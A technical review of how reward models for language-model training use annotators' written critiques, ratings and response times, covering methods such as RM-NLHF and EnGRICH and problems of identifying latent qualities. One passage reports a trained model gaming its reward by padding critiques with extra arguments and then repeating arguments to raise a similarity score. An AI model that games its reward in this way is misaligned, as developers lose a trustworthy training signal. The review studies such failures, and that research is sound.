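Annotators could also rate single responses against a fixed standard. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses two such standards to identify the average and spread of a response's scores, assuming the scores follow a normal distribution. Suppose "acceptable" means a score above 0 and "excellent" means a score above 1. If 84% of people find a response acceptable and 50% find it excellent, the average score and standard deviation are both 1. If only 69% find it acceptable and 50% still find it excellent,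 the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. This works only if everyone means the same thing by "acceptable", an assumption that attitude surveys with shared thresholds also rely on.

Whitfill and Slocum measured how much people care by asking five annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 judgments, which took about 6–10% longer than ordinary comparisons. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on comparisons. The first model had an advantage because it was trained to predict the same quantity, but the result shows that the amounts weren't just noise.

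The payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation to make annotators comparable. This is a sensible way to handle different attitudes to money, but it treats someone who cares a great deal about most prompts like someone who hardly cares about any. It would therefore remove the difference in intensity that matters in the Pell Grant example.

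*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes using the time annotators take to decide, which takes almost no effort to record. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so if annotators split 60–40 and both sides answer quickly, that would suggest firm disagreement. Slow answers are harder to interpret, because the annotators may just have had long responses to read.

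Written statements could supply several of these kinds of information. An annotator who writes "either is fine" has in effect abstained. If she writes "I always want the short version", she is describing a taste that should also affect her next judgment. "This dose could kill someone" suggests that she thinks one response is much worse than the other. To use such remarks in a reward model, a developer would need to know how likely people are to write them when they hold those views and when they don't.

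## How reward models learn from critiques and what they gain

Most current training methods use critiques to help a model judge responses, and few use them to learn about the person judging. Several of these methods use critiques that no person wrote.

### Writing a critique before giving a score

A standard reward model scores a response to a prompt in a single pass through the network. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, argue that this prevents explicit reasoning. Their model first writes a critique of the response, then scores the response with the critique as part of the input. It keeps the language model's original output layer for writing the critique and adds another for the score.

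Training this model requires a critique of every response. Ankner and colleagues say that human critiques would be ideal, but they used Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a much larger model, both to write the critiques and to decide which response in each pair was better. They trained a smaller model to imitate these critiques, then had it write its own critiques of the same responses. Finally, they trained it on its own critiques by minimizing

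$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+,c^+)-r(x,y^-,c^-)\big)-\lambda\left[\log p(c^+\mid x,y^+)+\log p(c^-\mid x,y^-)\right].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ is the preferred response, $y^-$ is the other response, $c^+$ and $c^-$ are their critiques, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The first term is the usual reward-model loss, except that each score also depends on a critique. The second term maintains the model's ability to write critiques, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

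Ankner and colleagues compared reward models that write critiques with standard reward models built from the same base models. On RewardBench, a test with 2,985 pairs of responses, writing critiques raised accuracy by 4.65 percentage points for a model with 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 points for one with 70 billion. The benefit was smaller when the reward models were used to pick the best of 16 responses. Writing critiques then raised the chosen responses' win rate against a fixed competitor by 1.84 points for the smaller model and 0.89 points for the larger one.

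Results were much worse when Ankner and colleagues trained the scoring layer on the larger model's critiques, presumably because the layer learned to rely on better critiques than it would get in use.

*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Critic-RM, a method for training reward models on critiques without using a larger model. A language model writes several critiques of each response and gives a score from 1 to 10 with each. Critic-RM keeps a pair of responses only if the one annotators preferred has the higher average score. The same model then summarizes or ranks the critiques to improve them. People supplied many of the preference labels but none of the critiques. Training focuses first on writing critiques and shifts towards predicting preferences in the final round. Yu and colleagues report accuracy gains of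 3.7% to 7.3% over standard reward models and over language models prompted to act as judges.

Critic-RM's filter discards every pair on which the model's own scores contradict the annotators' labels. Some of those labels are probably mistakes, but others could have given the model new information about people.

A separate model can also supply the critiques, but the results then depend heavily on the critic. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) reports that a reward model built on LLaMA-7B judged 54.5% of RewardBench's reasoning examples correctly without critiques. Critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised this to 75.0%, while critiques from the much weaker LLaMA-2-7B-Chat lowered it to 43.1%.

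Human critiques have been less useful as text to imitate. *MM-RLHF* (2025), a paper on models that handle images and text, found that training directly on annotators' concise reasons brought no significant improvement, and used enhanced versions instead. A plausible explanation is that annotators write down conclusions, such as "the law it quotes does not exist", without the steps a model would need to reach them.

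### Correct verdicts with poor critiques

Many developers now train generative reward models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several critiques of the same pair of responses, each ending in a verdict, and earns a reward for each verdict that matches the annotators' label. Because there are only two possible verdicts, one can easily match the label by luck.

Wang and colleagues, who call their method reward modeling from natural language human feedback (RM-NLHF), measured how often this happens. They took the HelpSteer3 validation set and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether the main arguments in a model's critique agreed with those in the human one. The table shows their results for three models from 2025:

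| Model | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts that had a poor critique | Poor critiques that led to a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 26% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 34% | 58% |
| RM-R1, 7 billion parameters | 65% | 44% | 45% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two if every wrong verdict had a poor critique, which Wang and colleagues found was almost always true. Its three figures are all close to 50%, as we would expect if models with poor critiques were guessing. On mathematics problems, where a guess is unlikely to be right, correct answers with invalid reasoning were very rare.

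"Poor" here means unlike the human critique. In the boiler example, a model might prefer the short letter because it sets a date for the repair. That reason is sensible, but the critique could count as poor because the annotator didn't mention it. Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand to check their method, which agreed with 45 of the labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged its own critiques in this comparison, which may have improved its figures.

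### Human critiques as a standard

RM-NLHF addresses this problem by giving a larger reward when a correct verdict comes with a critique that resembles the human one. A critique in an invalid format earns −1 and a wrong verdict earns 0. A correct verdict earns 1, plus a bonus of $\lambda$ if the similarity between the critiques is above 0.5. The similarity is

$$S = \frac{2m}{g+h},$$

where $g$ is the number of main arguments in the model's critique, $h$ is the number in the human critique, and $m$ is the number that match. A smaller language model, GPT-5 mini, does the counting. If the human critique identifies a fatal error, its instructions are to count only that error.

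Suppose the nonexistent law is a fatal error in the longer letter to the landlord, so that $h=1$. A critique that mentions the law and makes one other point has a similarity of $2/3$ and earns the bonus. With two other points, the similarity is $0.5$ and there is no bonus, so the formula discourages padding. Wang and colleagues first counted only the share of human arguments that the model mentioned, and the model learned to produce far too many arguments. Even with this formula, it later learned to repeat the same argument, so they had GPT-5 mini give repetitive critiques a score of zero.

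Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human critiques. For the others, a second model called MetaRM predicts the reward from the prompt, the responses and the generated critique. It learns from the pairs with human critiques and keeps learning as the reward model's critiques change. In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues withheld half of the human critiques and found that MetaRM's predictions worked about as well as the real critiques. Giving the bonus only where human critiques existed worked worse than ignoring the critiques. They attribute this to conflicting rewards.

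The most informative comparison removes the bonus and keeps the same data and settings. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 63.4% accuracy on seven benchmarks with the bonus and 61.6% without it, a gain of about 1.9 points. (The paper reports the average with the bonus as 64.8%, but its seven results average 63.4%.) The model also beat two generative reward models built on the same base, by 4.5 and 5.8 points, but those were trained on different data.

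Critiques aren't always worth writing for models of this size. Three standard reward models with 8 billion parameters, also trained on different data, averaged between 65.7% and 68.7% on the same benchmarks without writing critiques. The generative approach looked better in larger models, where RM-NLHF with 32 billion parameters reached 73.0%, compared with 71.8% for a standard reward model with 70 billion.

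The bonus also seems to help when the reward model is used to train a language model. Wang and colleagues trained one language model with RM-NLHF and another with a reward model that had learned only from verdicts. Averaged over four judges, the first won 52% of comparisons, lost 39% and tied the rest.

### Turning critiques into criteria

A single similarity score discards most of what a critique contains. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses human critiques to learn which points a good critique should cover. It trains on 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 pairs with only a preference label.

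A large language model, Qwen3.7-Max, turns each human critique into a short list of points that can be checked, such as "Response B quotes a law that does not exist". A smaller model then learns to write such lists from the prompt and responses alone, so it can also write them for pairs that have no human critique. Another model, the verifier, compares a generated critique with the list and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If $m$, $u$ and $e$ are the numbers of points with these three marks, the critique's score is

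$$q = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}.$$

A critique that matches three points, misses one and gets one wrong scores $6/9$, or 0.67. A correct verdict earns $1+0.5q$, so a better critique never makes up for a wrong verdict.

The score is useful even when every verdict is correct. The model writes eight critiques of each pair, and reinforcement learning favours those with above-average rewards. If only verdicts count and all eight are correct, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that pair. When the score also counts, one critique might score 0.8 and the other seven 0.4. Their rewards are then 1.4 and 1.2, with an average of 1.225, so the model becomes more likely to write critiques like the one that scored 0.8.

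If all eight verdicts are wrong, EnGRICH prompts the model to revise one of its critiques, which is shown with the verifier's marks. The revision replaces the original if its verdict is correct. The instructions don't reveal the right answer, but with only two possible verdicts, a revision could pass just by switching to the other verdict. Li and colleagues acknowledge that passing doesn't prove the evidence has improved.

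The model that writes the lists also keeps learning during this stage. For pairs with human critiques, it learns to write lists that produce the same ranking of the generated critiques as the human-derived list. For the other 48,000 pairs, it learns to write lists that give higher scores to critiques with correct verdicts.

Li and colleagues compared EnGRICH with several other methods, using two base models. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks, and the last three rows are versions of EnGRICH with one component removed:

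| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Reward for correct verdicts only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.2% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |
| EnGRICH without the reward for critique scores | 66.9% | 68.2% |
| EnGRICH using critique scores and revisions only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques | 67.2% | 67.4% |
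| EnGRICH with no further learning by the list writer | 66.2% | 66.7% |

EnGRICH gains about 3 points over rewarding correct verdicts alone. RM-NLHF gains almost nothing in this comparison, although Wang and colleagues found a 1.9-point gain using different base models and nearly three times as many pairs. Sampling alone gives each average a standard error of roughly half a point on benchmarks of these sizes, so the differences between RM-NLHF and the verdict-only method could easily be due to chance.

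In the last row, where the list writer stops learning after its initial training on human critiques, EnGRICH does about as well as the verdict-only method. The initial training is therefore not enough to produce the gain. The later training also uses human critiques, but four fifths of the pairs have only labels.

EnGRICH's critiques also agreed better with human ones. With Gemma3-12B, 17% of correct verdicts had a poor critique, compared with 26% without the reward for critique scores. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 28% and 34%. Some improvement on this measure is expected because the training rewards critiques for covering points taken from human critiques, so benchmark accuracy is a more independent test.

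Li and colleagues also varied the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000 while keeping all 60,000 labels. Accuracy and critique quality both improved as the number rose. But Qwen3.7-Max processed every human critique, so the amount of Qwen3.7-Max's work that the model learned from also rose, starting from none. A cleaner test would have Qwen3.7-Max write the lists with and without the human critiques as input.

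Results from a method called RC-GRPO give another hint about the value of human text. The method rewards agreement with human reasons, so it could use only the 12,000 pairs that had them. It still averaged 65.9% and 66.6%, close to the verdict-only method's results with all 60,000 pairs. The critiques may have made up for the 48,000 missing labels, or those labels may have added little. A verdict-only model trained on the same 12,000 pairs would have helped to settle this, but Li and colleagues don't report one.

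### Why a self-generated critique is not new evidence

The reduced form of a hybrid choice model suggests a limit on what generated critiques can contribute. This is an inference from the econometrics, and none of these papers makes the argument in this form.

Yu and colleagues come close to it, because they treat critiques as latent variables and sum over them:

$$P(y^+\succ y^-\mid x)=\sum_{c^+,\,c^-}P(y^+\succ y^-\mid c^+,c^-,x)\;p(c^+\mid y^+,x)\;p(c^-\mid y^-,x).$$

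The sum over critiques resembles the likelihood of a hybrid choice model, which averages over a person's possible attitudes. But the critiques depend only on the prompt and the responses, so after the summation the predicted preference does too. The result is a reduced form, and some model that never writes a critique could in principle make exactly the same predictions.

The same applies to any critique that a model generates from the prompt $x$ and the responses $y_A$ and $y_B$. Apart from these, the critique $c$ depends only on the random numbers used to sample its words, which have nothing to do with the annotator. If $\ell$ is the annotator's verdict, then

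$$P(\ell\mid x,y_A,y_B,c)=P(\ell\mid x,y_A,y_B).$$

A forecaster who already knew the probability on the right-hand side would learn nothing from the critique. An answer to an attitude question does improve the prediction, because the answer depends on the person's own attitude.

Real reward models don't have access to the probability on the right, so critiques can still improve them, for example by adding computation. Suppose a response gives $50\times4.18\times12$ as 3,009.6. The error is in the text, but a network may need to write out the multiplication to calculate the correct answer, 2,508.

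Critiques can also help a model learn more from limited training data, because a critique from a person or a stronger model can point to the feature that mattered. With enough labels, the model could learn the same thing without critiques.

Finally, the new model may be able to represent preferences that the old one couldn't. In the earlier example with 100 annotators, A beat B in 51% of comparisons, B beat C in 95%, and A beat C in 55%. A standard reward model that fits the first two figures must predict that A beats C about 95% of the time. RM-NLHF and EnGRICH take both responses as input together, so they could match all three figures. Critique-out-Loud and Critic-RM score each response separately, so they are much less able to do this.

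The workshop abstract for *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* makes the stronger claim that generated critiques let a model represent diverse preferences more faithfully by reasoning about several of them. They could, depending on how the model combines its critiques. For the group in the mixed logit example, half of whom like long answers, a model could write some critiques from each point of view. Ankner and colleagues average the scores from several critiques, which would predict that 73% of the group choose the long response, when 61% do. Averaging the choice probabilities would avoid this error.

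When each response gets a separate critique, the critique of the long response might reflect the view of someone who likes detail, while the critique of the short one reflects the view of someone who doesn't. Hybrid choice models avoid this inconsistency by using the same attitude for everything one person does. The experiments in the full paper can't show whether Critique-out-Loud captures differences between people, because all of its training labels came from one language model. Even a model that predicted the 61% correctly wouldn't identify which kind of person was judging.

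### What the ablations show

If the argument is right, critiques should be able to improve a reward model even when humans write none of them. Critique-out-Loud and Critic-RM both gained several points over standard reward models without human-written critiques.

Averaging over several generated critiques should also help only a little, since they are repeated attempts at the same judgment rather than independent reports from people. Ankner and colleagues found that averaging improved accuracy on reasoning tasks by at most 0.70 points for the smaller model and 0.49 for the larger.

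It is harder to tell which of the three explanations accounts for the main gains. In Ankner and colleagues' experiment, the standard reward model learned from the larger model's verdicts but not from its critiques, so the advantage could come from the larger model's knowledge as much as from the extra computation. Critic-RM had no larger model to learn from, so computation and better use of the labels are more likely explanations for its gains. *GRAM-R²* is also designed to get more from limited labels by using unlabelled data to teach a reward model to reason.

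EnGRICH's advantage over the verdict-only method is unlikely to come from extra computation, because both methods write critiques of similar length before their verdicts and read the two responses together. The advantage must instead come from better parameters learned in training. With Qwen3-4B, the largest gains were on a benchmark of human agreement about following instructions (6.4 points) and one of writing quality (5.1 points). The gain was only 1.3 points on RM-Bench, which includes mathematics and code. The model seems to have learned what people care about more than how to reason better, although the gains were more even with Gemma3-12B.

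Human critiques may have contributed to this, but the labels clearly mattered too. When the list writer stopped learning after its initial training, the gains on those two benchmarks fell to 1.7 and 1.3 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that supervision by human critiques may not be necessary, and call for more research.

These results fit the argument but are not a strong test of it, because human critiques could help during training even if the argument is correct. If it is correct, their benefit should shrink as the number of labels grows, provided the model is flexible enough and the labels cover the cases that matter. A developer could check this by training models with and without human critiques on 10,000, 100,000 and a million labelled pairs. None of these papers reports such an experiment.

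### When a person's own words are available

A person's critique depends on her tastes as well as on the responses. If a reward model could read the critique before scoring, it could gain information that it could not compute from the responses alone. In the group whose members disagree about length, the best prediction for an unknown person is a 61% chance of choosing the long response. If she has previously written that she always wants the short version, the prediction falls to 27%.

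None of the methods above works this way. RM-NLHF and EnGRICH use human critiques only in training, and afterwards the reward model judges from the prompt and responses. As with the explanations of lottery choices, the useful test would be whether a person's critiques predict her judgments of other pairs of responses.

People's words can also replace comparisons as the training data. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, used messages that people had sent to chatbots in ordinary conversations. A language model read each user's next message and classified her satisfaction with the previous response. This produced about 186,000 responses with labels on a four-level scale, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the probability that satisfaction is above each of the first three levels. Its score is

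$$R = 1+P(s>1)+P(s>2)+P(s>3),$$

where $s$ is the satisfaction level, so $R$ is the expected level. Like an ordered logit, this uses the order of the levels without assuming equal steps between them when fitting the data.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter model was competitive with standard reward models, including larger ones. It did better than all of them on the hardest part of RM-Bench, with 69.7% against 62.8% for the next best, but worse than most on RewardBench. Results also improved when the same amount of training data came from ten times as many users. Here the information about preferences clearly comes from human text, because there are no comparisons. The reward model's input still doesn't include a new user's words about the response it is scoring, so it can predict only how satisfied people in general would be in that conversation.

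Users' reactions are also a selective sample. Of 10,000 sampled follow-up messages, 82% expressed no clear opinion of the response, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. Some users complained when a chatbot had correctly refused a sensitive request, and Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 such cases. Without this correction, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on sensitive requests, where it should prefer refusals, and rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on ordinary requests, where it should prefer helpful answers. The complaints were probably sincere, so the correction replaced what these users wanted with a judgment about what the chatbot should do.

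## Giving a critique a measurement equation

RM-NLHF, EnGRICH and similar methods have no equation for how an annotator's opinion of two responses produces the words of her critique. Wang and colleagues come close in an appendix, where they write the ideal reward as a weighted sum of qualities such as factual accuracy and politeness, and say that a critique points out both the qualities and their weights. But they don't model how it does so. They also let the weights change with every pair of responses, so a large difference in a minor quality explains a choice as well as a small difference in an important one.

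### Perceptions, weights and words

Suppose that annotator $n$ compares responses A and B in pair $i$. Let $q_{ni}$ be a list of $K$ numbers that say how much better she finds A than B on each of $K$ qualities, and let $w_n$ list how much each quality matters to her. A hybrid choice model of her verdict and critique could then be

$$q_{ni} = Gx_i + \omega_{ni}, \qquad P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w_n'q_{ni}}}, \qquad c_{ni} = \Lambda q_{ni} + s_n + e_{ni}.$$

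The first equation, the structural one, predicts the quality differences from $x_i$, the differences between the features that a network computes from the two texts. The term $\omega_{ni}$ is the part of the annotator's view that the texts don't predict. In the choice equation, $w_n'q_{ni}$ multiplies each quality difference by its weight and adds up the results. In the last equation, the measurement equation, $c_{ni}$ is a list of coded features of the critique, such as how strongly it credits A with being more accurate. $\Lambda$ is a table of loadings with a row for each feature and a column for each quality, $s_n$ is the annotator's style, and $e_{ni}$ is error. Real features often take only a few values, so an ordered logit might fit them better, but the argument would be the same.

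In the boiler example, the two qualities are correctness and tone. The annotator finds the short letter A more correct by 1 unit and worse in tone by 1 unit, so $q = (1, -1)$. If correctness matters twice as much to her as tone, with $w = (2, 1)$, the reward gap is $2 - 1 = 1$ and she prefers A with probability 0.73.

In the terms that transport researchers use, $q$ is a set of perceptions and $w$ is closer to an attitude. "The law it quotes does not exist" is a remark about $q$, while "I always want the short version" is about $w$. Most critiques are of the first kind, because developers ask annotators to describe particular responses. An annotator forms new perceptions of every pair but keeps roughly the same weights and style, so the likelihood averages over $q$ separately for each pair and over $w$ and $s$ only once per annotator:

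$$L_n = \iint \prod_i \left[\int P(\ell_{ni} \mid w, q)\, g(c_{ni} \mid q, s)\, f(q \mid x_i)\, dq\right] h(w, s)\, dw\, ds,$$

where $\ell_{ni}$ is her verdict on pair $i$. A model that treated $q$ as a fixed trait of the annotator, like the car-centric attitude in the Swiss survey, would take her complaint about one bad letter as evidence about her opinion of every other response.

The features also have to recur across pairs. Li and colleagues turn critiques into checklists, but they write a new checklist for each pair. A point like "Response B quotes a law that does not exist" applies to only one pair, so nobody could estimate its loading, but a broader feature like "Finds a factual error in B" could apply to thousands.

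### Many sets of qualities fit the same data

Take any invertible $K \times K$ matrix $M$, and replace the qualities $q$ with the mixtures $Mq$. If the weights become $M^{-\top}w$, where $M^{-\top}$ is the inverse transpose of $M$, and the loadings become $\Lambda M^{-1}$, then

$$(M^{-\top}w)'(Mq) = w'M^{-1}Mq = w'q, \qquad (\Lambda M^{-1})(Mq) = \Lambda q.$$

Replacing $G$ with $MG$ and $\omega$ with $M\omega$ completes the change. Every verdict and critique keeps the same probability, so no amount of data can show which version is right. Cui and Xu (2025), in *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models*, describe this problem, called rotation indeterminacy, for a broad class of models, including models of yes-or-no answers.

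The boiler example has many equivalent versions. One replaces tone with "credibility", defined as correctness plus tone. Another replaces correctness with "overall quality", defined as twice correctness plus tone. The matrices are

$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_2 = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

With three features of the critique, the versions are:

| | Correctness, tone | Correctness, credibility | Overall quality, tone |
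|---|---|---|---|
| Quality differences | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Weights | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Reward gap | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loadings of "A is more accurate" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Loadings of "A is more professional" | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Loadings of "A is readier to send" | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |

All three versions predict values of 1, −1 and 0 for the three features, apart from style and error, but their weights differ. Correctness has twice the weight of tone in the first version and the same weight as credibility in the second, while tone has no weight in the third. Correctness has a smaller weight in the second version because raising it while holding credibility fixed means lowering tone by the same amount, for a net change of $2 - 1 = 1$.

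Since $M$ has $K^2$ entries, the model needs at least $K^2$ restrictions, plus $K$ more to fix the origins. The origins are easier to fix because swapping A and B should reverse the sign of every quality difference. Zero therefore means "no difference" unless annotators favour the response on the left.

Five qualities ($K = 5$) require 25 restrictions. According to the count in *A factor mixture analysis model for multivariate binary data* (2010), setting every variance to 1 and every correlation to 0 provides $K(K+1)/2 = 15$ of them, which leaves 10 still to impose. Zero correlations are also hard to believe, because a careful writer tends to get both the facts and the tone right.

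With two qualities, the model needs six restrictions, but the reference indicators that Bierlaire and colleagues recommend would supply only four, so they don't rule out mixtures of the two. Attitude surveys often avoid the problem by assigning each statement to a single attitude, which sets its other loadings to zero, but critiques don't come with such assignments.

### When the ambiguity matters

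A developer who only wants the total reward can ignore this problem, because every version gives the same $w'q$ for every pair and so trains the same language model. The problem matters when someone uses the qualities separately.

The two versions make the same predictions with their original weights, but their predictions can differ if a developer doubles the weight on correctness. For a pair with $q = (1, -3)$, both versions start with a reward gap of −1, so A wins 27% of the time. In the first version, doubling the weight gives a gap of $4 - 3 = 1$, and A wins 73% of the time. In the second version, the same pair has differences of $(1, -2)$, so doubling the weight gives a gap of $2 - 2 = 0$, a tie.

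Comparisons between annotators have the same weakness. A second annotator with weights of $(2, 3)$ values correctness as much as the first does but cares more about tone. In the second version, her weights become $(-1, 3)$, and she appears to dislike correct answers.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes a model in which everyone shares the same features of a response but has their own weights. It learns the features from rankings alone, so nobody has to explain their criteria. The version makes no difference if a developer estimates all of a new user's weights freely from her own choices, but it does if the developer sets a weight by hand. For example, if the user says she doesn't care about tone and the developer sets the weight on tone to zero in the third version, the resulting weights of $(1, 0)$ still reward tone half as much as correctness.

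More flexible models have the same problem. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a network can separate what affects the reward from spurious factors, but the network identifies the relevant part only up to an invertible transformation. That may be enough to remove a spurious factor, but not to label one of the network's internal values "correctness".

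### Features that measure one quality

The most direct remedy is to find, for each quality, a feature that responds only to that quality. A feature that measures only correctness has a loading of 1 on correctness and 0 on the other $K - 1$ qualities. One such feature per quality fixes $K^2$ loadings, so $M$ must be the identity matrix.

This works only if the features are as pure as she assumes. Suppose annotators call a letter "professional" partly because it is correct, so that the true loadings are $(0.5, 1)$. If she sets them to $(0, 1)$, her "tone" becomes tone plus half of correctness, and the weight on correctness falls from 2 to 1.5, but the fit doesn't get worse. A second feature for tone, such as "A is more polite", would reveal the mistake unless it was impure in the same proportion.

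Even correct zeros may not be enough. *Weak Identification in Low-Dimensional Factor Models with One or Two Factors* (2022) lists further necessary conditions for two latent variables: at least five measures in total, and at least three that respond to each variable. Four critique features and the verdict would give exactly five measures.

A developer who doesn't know which features are pure could use an algorithm to look for them. *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using $L^p$ Losses and Related Inference Problems* (2022) describes a method that starts from any solution and searches for the equivalent one whose loadings are closest to having many zeros. In the boiler example, counting zeros wouldn't distinguish the first two versions, because each has two. The approach also seems ill suited to annotators who praise everything about a response they like, since every feature would then reflect several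 qualities.

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) uses a language model to define the qualities. The model writes reasons for choosing each option in a sample of pairs, condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as "privacy" for moral dilemmas, and judges which options rank higher on each dimension. For each one, a regression then finds the direction in a text encoder's 4,096-number embeddings that best predicts those rankings. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing movies, models restricted to the named dimensions predicted new choices better than models restricted to random ones.

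That result supports the set of dimensions as a whole more than their names, because mixtures of the same ten directions could make the same predictions. A better test of the names came from showing participants, after each choice, a description of what the model had inferred about them and letting them correct it. Using the corrections improved accuracy further, which would be unlikely if the direction labelled "privacy" had little to do with what people mean by privacy. But the method may be harder to apply to reward models, because the named dimensions captured only 6% of the variation among responses from language models, compared with 14–17% among moral dilemmas, movies and wines.

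### Rating questions and several critics

Developers could also add a question next to the critique box that asks annotators how much more accurate A is than B. Because the question asks only about accuracy, its loadings on the other features can be set to zero, at least if annotators can judge accuracy without being swayed by tone. Asking it for a random sample of pairs might be enough, since the answers are used to fix the meaning of the features in all the other critiques.

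The order of the questions matters. Baburajan and colleagues found in earlier work that writing an answer influences the ratings that follow. Putting the rating questions first could lead annotators to write about whatever those questions cover. Randomizing the order would at least show how large these effects are.

There is some evidence that a few coarse ratings can make a reward model more accurate. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* tests ratings against two fixed standards, such as "acceptable" and "excellent", on public datasets. For one 3-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer3 data, these ratings raised accuracy on RewardBench from 79.4% to between 79.9% and 83.8%, depending on their source. In tests with a smaller model, half of the ratings worked nearly as well as all of them. However, the ratings came from other reward models and language models, so some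 of the gain may reflect what those models had learned in training. Ratings of overall quality also fix only the scale of the total reward, so a developer would need separate ratings to distinguish correctness from tone.

Having several critics per pair also makes it possible to estimate how much of the variation in their scores reflects quality they all perceive. Suppose two annotators each score how strongly their own critique favours A's accuracy, each annotator's scores have a variance of 1.5, and the covariance between them across pairs is 0.6. If both loadings are 1 and the errors are uncorrelated, shared perception of quality accounts for 0.6/1.5, or 40%, of the variance. The rest is private opinion, style and error. Comparing one annotator's critique with another's verdict also avoids any error common to one person's critique and verdict.

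HelpSteer3-Preference has enough critics per pair for this calculation, but its developers filtered out much of the disagreement, which probably inflates the result. Adding critics does not determine the rotation, because the covariances between two annotators' features depend on the loadings and qualities only through $\Lambda q$, which $M$ leaves unchanged.

### Do words mean the same to different annotators?

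Suppose most annotators use "professional" purely for tone, while those with legal training use it partly for correctness, with loadings of $(0.5, 1)$ on correctness and tone. A model that assumes $(0, 1)$ for everyone will estimate the legally trained annotators' weight on correctness as 1.5, when it is 2, the same as everyone else's. The difference in how they use the word then appears in the estimates as a difference in values.

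Psychologists call the required property measurement invariance. To compare weights between groups, a researcher needs the same loadings in both, at least for the features that define the qualities. To compare average perceptions, she also needs the same intercepts, because some people praise more than others at the same perceived quality. The usual test is to fit the model with equal loadings across groups and again with separate ones, then check whether the equal loadings fit significantly worse. She can't let every loading differ, because each group could then have its own $M$ and comparing their weights would be meaningless.

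Developers have an advantage over survey researchers because they can edit the responses that annotators critique. Adding a false citation to a letter without changing its style should change how often annotators mention accuracy. If it also changes how often the lawyers write "professional", but not how often other annotators do, the word probably means something different to the lawyers. The lawyers might instead perceive the tone of an inaccurate letter as worse, so it would be useful to ask annotators to rate tone as well.

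*PEBS* (2026) starts from the observation that annotators use a 0–100 scale differently, so a reward model trained on their pooled scores fits an average rater who matches no actual person. Critiques have a similar problem with length, because a 50-word critique has less room for praise or complaint than a 250-word one.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises a more basic doubt, arguing that collecting comparisons assumes each person has a preference about a response and the task captures it. It argues that both assumptions hold to varying degrees. The same doubt applies to $q$. If an annotator has no opinion of a letter's tone until she has to give one on a form, equal loadings won't make her answer meaningful. Asking her to critique the same pair again some weeks later would be one way to check whether she had an opinion.

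### An anchor on Twitter

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, fitted a latent variable model to the behaviour of millions of Twitter users. The latent variable was whether a user valued a notification about a tweet, and the indicators included opening it, replying and retweeting. To give "value" a meaning, Milli and colleagues chose pressing the "See less often" button as an anchor and assumed that nobody presses it on something they value.

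An invented example shows how an anchor works. Suppose that users value half of their notifications, never press the button on those, and press it on 10% of the others. If they press it on 2% of the notifications they open, then $2/10 = 20\%$ of the opened ones were unwanted, and the chance that a user valued an opened notification is 80%.

This calculation assumes that, for a notification of a given value, opening it has no effect on whether people press the button. But people were more likely to press the button after opening a notification, probably because they had to look before they could judge. Suppose that 20% of opened notifications are unwanted, and that users press the button on 30% of those. Then 6% of opened notifications lead to a press, and the calculation gives the unwanted share as 60% instead of 20%. If 12% led to a press, it would give 120%.

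Milli and colleagues ran into exactly this. Their first model assumed that all behaviours were independent given value, and it produced negative probabilities for almost all of them. A second model allowed for technical prerequisites, such as having to open a tweet before replying, but it still implied that most behaviours were signs of low value. Only when they also let clicking and opening affect the anchor did the results look sensible:

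| Probability that the user valued the notification, given that she | Independent behaviours | Prerequisites only | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked on it | 0 (negative before correction) | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Replied | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

This warning also applies to the critique model, which assumes conditional independence too. An annotator who reads closely will find more errors and more strengths, so her remarks will be correlated even after accounting for the quality of the responses.

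The exact probabilities are less trustworthy. Milli and colleagues assumed that half of all notifications were valuable. To estimate one part of the model, they also assumed that none of the notifications sent at random were valuable. They added the last links after seeing that the second model's results were implausible, so the plausibility of the final results is weaker evidence. They recommend comparing the measure with users' survey answers, but they don't report doing so.

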